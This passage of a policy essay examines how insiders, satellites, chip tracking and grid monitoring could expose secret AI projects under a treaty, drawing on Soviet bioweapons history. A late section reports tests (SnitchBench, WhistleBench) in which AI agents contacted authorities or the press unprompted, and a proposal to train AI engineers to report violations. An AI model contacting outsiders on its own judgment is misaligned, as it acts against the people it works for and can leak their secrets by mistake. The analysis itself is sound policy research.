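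Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied Asian honeybees, had a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague tested this in Thailand in March 1984. They saw a swarm leave its nests, fly too high to be easily visible, and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. Refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks looked at leaves spotted with bee droppings and identified the spots as the poison. Chinese villagers had made the same mistake in 1976.

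The refugees' accounts were less independent than their number suggested. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, notes that nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two camps run by former officers of a Hmong army that the CIA had supported. Even refugees who had never met could have mistaken bee droppings for poison. If villagers would report poison after bee droppings fell, whether or not anyone had attacked them, each report has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and even 400 reports do not change the odds that an attack took place.

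According to Tucker, Watson came to suspect fungal poisons partly by matching the refugees' symptoms and partly from secret intelligence about the Soviet biological weapons program. Her suspicion of Moscow was well founded, but it was not evidence of what was on the leaves.

The dispute has never fully ended. Tucker wrote that Washington had not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia. For *Yellow Rain* (2022), Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents and interviewed 48 people with expert knowledge. They object that bees can't explain similar reports from Afghanistan, where nobody has recorded bee defecation flights. This fairly limits the bee theory, but it isn't evidence that the samples from Laos and Cambodia were a weapon. Meselson and Robinson allow that some refugees who described smoke of other colors may have encountered tear gas, phosphorus or marker rounds.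 They helped develop the bee explanation and are hardly neutral, but government laboratories in Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Sweden and the United States also found that the yellow samples matched bee droppings.

The Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain* page quotes several lessons from their work, including avoiding leading questions and having a second laboratory confirm any chemical finding. An even simpler check, looking at the samples under a microscope, would have helped. American investigators had the first yellow spots in 1979, but no one identified the pollen in them this way until three years later.

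## How would insider reporting work under an AI treaty?

As of December 2026, no treaty limited the development of AI. The closest arrangement was a dialogue that the United States and China agreed to that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would also share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. Insiders therefore have no breach of agreed limits to report.

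Several researchers have proposed ways insiders could report violations if governments agreed to limit AI. Pasechnik had to defect to tell another government that the Soviet Union was breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the most detailed proposal, someone in his position could tell an inspector during a routine appointment, without having to defect.

### Why the proposals rely on people

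*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, which it calls personnel-based verification, are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

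Whistleblowers reveal a violation on purpose, while people in interviews may reveal one by accident, for instance by contradicting a colleague. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers even if the suspected government refuses to cooperate. Countries with weak agencies could rely on other countries' stronger ones. For example, under a US-Chinese agreement, a third country might trust the United States and China to monitor each other.

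Personnel-based verification could start soonest, because it needs no new technology and the hardware layers still have unsolved technical problems. Baker and colleagues suggest that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and they call the six layers "largely independent". Both claims look optimistic for the three personnel-based layers. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, and a scientist too loyal to report a violation would probably also lie in an interview and refuse to help a foreign spy.

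Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of the three layers has a 50 percent chance of exposing a secret project. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If they all fail in the same cases, the chance is still 50 percent. The real figure would probably fall in between, since intercepting messages can work even if no insider is disloyal.

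*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also gives human sources a central role. It builds on a draft treaty that Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs and some kinds of AI research. The 2026 paper catalogs 28 mechanisms that could help enforce the research ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves, five monitor declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous technology from spreading.

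Among the eight mechanisms against secret projects, Scher puts whistleblowers first, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, polygraphs and sting operations. The order reflects his informal, untested judgment of costs and benefits. But he has good reason to doubt that remote sensors would be enough. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A satellite can spot a giant data center but not eight chips in an office. But a project that small would also have few human witnesses, especially if AI systems did much of the research.

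For organizations that cooperate, Scher prefers automated checks, such as having an AI system review their code. He also lists some low-effort measures that might encourage reporting. World leaders could publicly declare that secret AI work is a serious offense even when a superior orders it. He compares this to a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Companies could also have five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research was under way, although he concedes this wouldn't stop a highly competent cheater.

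### A routine visit to the verifier

A government hiding a violation could stop whistleblowers from getting any messages out. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted internet services don't help someone who is on camera or whose computer the authorities have tampered with. They propose that the verifier, meaning the foreign government or international agency that checks compliance, should have a secure building near a company's offices. The treaty would require the company to send relevant employees there regularly for private conversations. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length wouldn't reveal who had reported a violation.

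A dishonest company might send the verifier only people it trusted, or impostors. The verifier could search research papers and social media for employees the company had left out, check whether the people it sent knew what their jobs required, and judge whether the number of employees was plausible. These checks would work much better for a well-known company than for a secret laboratory whose staff had stopped publishing.

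During the visit, employees could read what their company had declared about their own work. If the company declared that a group of chips was used in March to answer customers' questions, an engineer who had used those chips that month to train a new model would know the declaration was false, even if she didn't know the training was illegal. Probably few people at Biopreparat's institutes could compare their work with what Moscow was telling other governments.

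The company would not want the verifier to read all its declarations, which might include training code. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest putting them on a computer in a room where both sides have a representative but only the employee can see the screen. The verifier would take away only a hash, a short code that is computed from the files and changes if anyone alters them. By comparing hashes, the verifier could tell whether the company had shown its employees one set of declarations and used another elsewhere.

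The two sides would also agree in advance on what employees could disclose. Employees could describe a violation in general terms and say where to investigate, but they could not hand over models, data or code. The verifier would have to keep to agreed questions, and the company could ask its employees whether an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets. However, managers could also use these conversations to intimidate employees.

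Financial rewards might persuade more people to come forward, but they might also tempt people to invent violations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after investigators independently confirm an allegation. This would prevent payments for false allegations better than the test of technical plausibility that Curveball passed.

None of this would necessarily work against a government that kept its project small and chose its staff for their loyalty, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Regular visits would have given the thousands of people at Koltsovo who lacked top clearance a chance to report odd details, but many might not have known which details mattered.

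### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

People would decide whether to use such an office partly based on what they expect to happen afterward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases picked at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri typically spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

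| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Were unjustly fired | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report outside the organization | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organization | At least 83% |

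The figures are ranges because the sources don't always show whether someone suffered retaliation. The lower figure is correct if none of the unclear cases involved retaliation, and the upper figure is correct if all of them did.

The sample has a serious bias because it includes only people who reported something and became known for it. Beri and Baker think this explains why so few sought anonymity, since an anonymous source is less likely to become famous. The same bias may inflate the retaliation figure, because being fired or threatened makes a better news story. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, a 95 percent range for the share who suffered retaliation would run from about 37 to 83 percent.

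Most of these whistleblowers had moral reasons, but that doesn't show that most people with moral reasons become whistleblowers. Plenty of Soviet weapons scientists had doubts and stayed silent. Beri and Baker tried to account for this by looking at colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and didn't report it, but the information was too sparse to publish. Their finding on motives has some support from an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, which found that the top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the whistleblowers stood to gain a share of any money recovered. Half of them reported stress-related health problems.

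Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, including anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, an advice service and enough staff to handle the tips. They also favor large financial rewards. Money motivated only about a quarter of the people in their sample, but just four had used a legal process that could have paid them. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and made awards to 47 people.

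The SEC's formula would be hard to copy in a treaty. It works because companies pay fines, whereas a government that breaks an arms control agreement usually pays none, so a reward of 30 percent of the fine would attract few AI researchers. A treaty would probably need a fund that paid fixed amounts. Scher and colleagues also see a political problem, since governments may regard such rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

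### The laws that protect AI workers now

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, use his case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) to argue that ordinary whistleblower laws fit AI badly. Those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

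California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects insiders who warn about some dangers. But Sayidali and colleagues object that the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An accident the size of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, with 77 documented cases, would only just qualify.

The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously. As Scher and colleagues note, the act also extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. An employee can therefore go to a body above the national government, which is closer to what a treaty would need than anything in American law. But the act does not cover AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so a secret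 military project would fall outside it.

At the beginning of December 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties had introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would cover workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to people's health or safety or to national security, even if nobody had broken a law. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page listed the bill as still in committee in July 2026.

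Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried another route in June 2026, proposing nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members were still pushing in November to add other measures to that bill, including limits on chip exports. A discussion draft in the House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), has its own section against retaliation. Supporters will have to start again with any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027.

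Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Grassley's bill could leave out evaluators a company hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The June amendment would cover contractors, which should help the evaluators.

### Protection from an employer and from a state

These laws work when a company has done something wrong and the government is willing to help the person who reports it. Under a treaty, the government itself might be cheating. One of the main threats Scher considers is a secret national project to build superintelligence, like the Manhattan Project. A government running such a project would control the police, the borders and the courts where a whistleblower might seek protection. It could also classify the project, and telling a foreign inspector about classified work is normally a crime.

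A good employment law might have given Mirzayanov his job back after the institute dismissed him, but it would not have stopped the Security Ministry from arresting him.

| Threat to the insider | Usually comes from | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job or shares | Employer | A domestic law against retaliation |
| A lawsuit over a secrecy agreement | Employer | A law that makes such terms unenforceable |
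| Surveillance and blocked messages | State, or employer | Routine private visits to the verifier |
| Prosecution for revealing secrets | State | A treaty exemption written into domestic law |
| A travel ban or pressure on relatives | State | Safe passage and asylum for the whole family |

Scher and colleagues try to address both kinds of threat. Their draft covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who provide credible information in good faith, along with at-risk family members and close associates. Governments would have to protect these people from dismissal, harassment, imprisonment, criminal charges and restrictions on movement. No one could use a secrecy agreement to punish a protected disclosure. Governments would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

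According to Scher and colleagues, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system give informants no protection from their own government beyond what that country's laws already provide. The precedents they found for asylum come from the countries that took people in. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and another in 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

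Taking in whistleblowers is easier than getting them out. A travel document helps only if border guards honor it, and a government caught cheating would have a strong reason to tell them not to. Doing so would be a second violation, since the draft treats mistreating a whistleblower as a breach in itself. This could be useful, because other countries might find it easier to prove that a scientist was in prison than that a laboratory was doing banned research. But the government could also jail the scientist for tax evasion and deny any connection to the whistleblowing.

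Asylum could also attract fabricators, and Curveball probably wanted to stay in Germany more than he wanted money. Granting asylum only for confirmed stories, as with rewards, would be cruel to honest whistleblowers whose evidence nobody could check. The draft requires only credible information given in good faith. That is more humane, but officials would have to decide separately whether to shelter someone and whether to believe them.

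The draft also gives private conversations less protection than Baker and colleagues do. It allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, but lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Few researchers would accuse their government of breaking the treaty while one of its officials was in the room. The draft's anonymous reporting channels would partly make up for this if researchers could reach them safely.

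A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, far less time than Biopreparat had to clean up before January 1991. But an executive council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, would first have to approve the inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, much as Moscow could veto an investigation under the BWC. *Article X*, a parallel version of the text published online, requires only a majority, but that still means both members while the council has only two.

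## Would insiders expose a secret AI project sooner than Soviet insiders did?

All these reporting schemes depend on somebody deciding to use them. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and more than 14 years passed before one of them told a foreign government what it was for. AI researchers in democratic countries are much freer than Soviet scientists were, and many already say publicly that their work worries them. But a secret AI project could be far smaller than Biopreparat and might soon need very few people. If a government is determined to hide the project, its small size probably matters more than the researchers' greater freedom to speak.

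### Freer people

Pasechnik had to ask his superiors for a trip to France, whereas an AI researcher in California can fly abroad, call a journalist or take a job with a competitor. Sayidali and colleagues describe a June 2024 letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

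A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signers that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

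The letter is weaker evidence about whistleblowing than it seems from the numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it, so his employees weren't defying him, and nobody had to reveal a secret. Another letter that year is more relevant. In it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees accused government officials of pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits on military work, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That kind of defiance would matter most if the government itself was cheating.

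Soviet weapons scientists with similar doubts seldom talked, though, and the managers of a secret AI project could avoid hiring anyone who had signed a public letter.

Speaking up can still end a career. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and she denies the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, which is itself a warning to her former coworkers. In October, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cited more recent firings at OpenAI as a reason not to leave oversight to the companies. Late amendments to California's SB 53 also narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

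A treaty could give AI staff a safe, routine way to reach a foreign inspector, which no Soviet scientist had. That might raise the disclosure rate more than any change in attitudes. Channels inside a project would help less. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project have protected communication channels and formal ways to dissent. These could catch dangerous mistakes, but if the government had ordered a treaty violation, complaints would go to the people responsible for it.

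### Fewer people, chosen more carefully

Baker and colleagues counted the people whom companies credited for some well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out people who build and maintain data centers, some of whom could also notice a violation. Even so, the totals are far smaller than the Soviet germ weapons program's 60,000 people.

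A state could vet and watch a small AI team much more closely than the KGB could watch dozens of institutes. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a future in which a powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumors about it. The freedom that researchers have in California would do little to expose such a model.

### The Soviet rate applied to 500 people

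Suppose a secret project has 500 informed staff, about as many people as Meta credited for Llama 3. If one in ten people in the Soviet program knew what it was for, the Soviet disclosure rate was about 12 per million people per year (11.5 before rounding). At that rate, the expected number of reports from 500 people is:

500 × 11.5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00575 per year

At the Soviet rate, we would expect one report in roughly 170 years. An even chance of a report within one year would require a rate r of about 1,390 per million, or 120 times the Soviet rate (solving 1 − e^(−500r) = 0.5).

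| Source of the rate | Disclosures per million people per year | Average wait with 500 informed staff | Chance of a report within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet program to October 1989, one in ten informed | 11.5 | 174 years | 0.6% |
| Soviet program from then to the end of 1992, one in ten informed | About 100 | 20 years | 5% |
| Soviet program to October 1989, only those with top clearance | 160 | 12.5 years | 8% |
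| FBI forensic scandal, as estimated by Grimes | About 240 | 8 years | 11% |
| Rate needed for an even chance | About 1,390 | 1.4 years | 50% |

The needed rate, one report a year for about every 720 informed people, is high by these standards but not absurd. If each of the 13 signatures on the "Right to Warn" letter counted as a report, they would have met that rate in a workforce of up to 9,400. This comparison is generous because the signers exposed no secret project and didn't risk prison for treason, but it suggests what worried people might do if they had a safe way to report.

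The 170-year estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast, because it depends mostly on a single defection and on the guess that one Soviet employee in ten was informed. Even if that guess is exactly right, with only one defection to go on, the average wait could be anywhere from about 48 years to more than 6,000.

The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently and that the chance of reporting never changes. Grimes states these assumptions in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where he calls the process "memoryless". Real people influence each other, and their circumstances change. AI staff who can invoke a treaty and visit an inspector might be hundreds of times more likely to report than Soviet scientists were, while a dozen loyal officers might never report anything. Still, the arithmetic shows that a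 treaty can't rely on the number of insiders alone to expose a small project, as it perhaps could with one the size of Biopreparat.

### When AI systems do the research

The number of human witnesses may also shrink. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Until then a secret project needs both experts and chips, but afterward, he writes, "only compute is needed". Baker and colleagues think some people would remain as managers, overseers and data center staff, but agree that automation could weaken every method that relies on personnel.

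Grimes's original formula fits a group of constant size. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, gives a version for a group whose size changes, which also removes the impossible falling curve in the first paper:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

Here φ(t) is the chance of a leak per year at time t, which is close to the number of people multiplied by the disclosure rate when both are small. Suppose, for example, that a project starts with 500 people and its staff halves every year as AI systems take over. However long the project runs, its staff will never accumulate more than about 720 person-years. At the Soviet rate, the chance that anyone ever reports the project is 0.8 percent. At a rate 120 times higher, it is 63 percent, so more than a third of such projects would never produce a human report.

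### What satellites can see

Even if few people work on a secret AI project, its chips need power and cooling. The research group Epoch AI publishes a map of large data centers, including Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, which uses 691 megawatts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the group estimated Prometheus's capacity from land use maps, permits for gas turbines, and pictures of cooling equipment. A closed country would publish fewer permits, so analysts would depend more on the pictures.

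Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That figure comes from a single study, whose software recognized every data center in its sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones. At a tenth of that size, a data center's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

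Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would stay unaccounted for after further work. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

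The remainder could still be dangerous. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China, starting a year before a deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. In the post, the team reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects. Even 0.1 percent of today's chips is about 20,000. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 20,000 H100s running for two years could train a model with 10^27 operations. That is a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

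From above, a data center training a banned model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. In this respect, it is more like a Soviet vaccine plant than the Krasnoyarsk radar, whose shape and direction gave away its purpose. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to other checks.

Electricity records can also help reveal a secret AI project. Parshall cites research showing that training and ordinary use draw power in different patterns. He also calculates that 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty would leave unregistered, use about as much electricity as 20 American homes and run around the clock. They would usually stand out if they had their own meter. The Canadian utility BC Hydro found illegal cannabis farms with similar power use by comparing the electricity it sent out with the amount its meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by more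 than 80 percent.

Chips hidden among larger electrical loads would not show up directly, so someone would have to inspect buildings. In many of Parshall's scenarios, that would take about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors already make, some 30,000 a year. This approach works best inside a country that is willing to share its grid data, because a foreign government can't read a rival's electricity meters by satellite.

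None of these methods would find the smallest projects, and Scher's evidence suggests that much research needs only a few chips. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a large site takes extra contractors and money, so trying to evade satellites can increase the number of people who could expose the project.

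### Could the AI systems report the violation?

If AI systems replace the engineers on a secret project, they might also replace them as the witnesses who could expose it. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a treaty could require developers to train every automated AI engineer to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two sets of tests of similar behavior. SnitchBench measures how often AI agents contact the authorities or the press after finding evidence of great harm, while WhistleBench varies conditions such as the agent's instructions and available tools. These tests have shown that AI agents can report wrongdoing without being told to.

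Baker and colleagues raise the objection that people could remove the behavior or never build it in, but answer that those people would themselves be potential whistleblowers. That increases the chance of exposure only a little if three trusted engineers are enough to remove the behavior or leave it out.

An AI system may also fail to recognize a violation. Code for a banned training run can look just like code for a permitted one, and the run may be illegal because nobody declared the chips. An AI agent could check this only if it had access to the declarations and a way to reach an inspector, and a secret military network would probably offer neither. Companies would also hesitate to use a system that might send their trade secrets to a foreign government by mistake. Reports from a thousand copies of one model would be no more reliable than a single report if the copies all made the same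 mistake.

### False reports

Making it easier to report would also bring in more mistaken reports. If 10,000 researchers each visited an inspector every year, and one in 1,000 sincerely but wrongly reported a violation, inspectors would receive ten false reports a year. If there were a 5 percent chance that a secret project existed, and an even chance that someone would report it that year, they should expect 0.025 true reports a year. Only about one report in 400 would be true. These numbers are invented, but true reports will be rare whenever violations are.

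AI may make it harder to tell real informants from fabricators. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise. That may be true of sources whom officers can meet and question, but a fabricator could now use a chatbot to supply the kind of technical detail that made Curveball convincing. Inspectors would do better to ask where the chips are, since a building's power use is much harder to invent than technical detail.

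### Months instead of years

Pasechnik's information led to an inspection after 15 months and an official admission after two and a half years. AI can change a great deal in that time. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up about five months later, according to an OpenAI official quoted by The Washington Times (2025). No insider had to expose DeepSeek because its research was public, yet Washington was still caught off guard, as Fist told Congress.

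Nuclear inspectors had more time. Every weapons program they missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb, as Baker found.

A treaty might slow the AI race enough to give inspectors time as well. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Parshall aims to find hidden chips within two years, because under such a treaty a longer training run would fall behind one started later with better methods. Over two years, the chance of at least one report from 500 people would be about 1 percent at the Soviet rate and 21 percent at the FBI rate.
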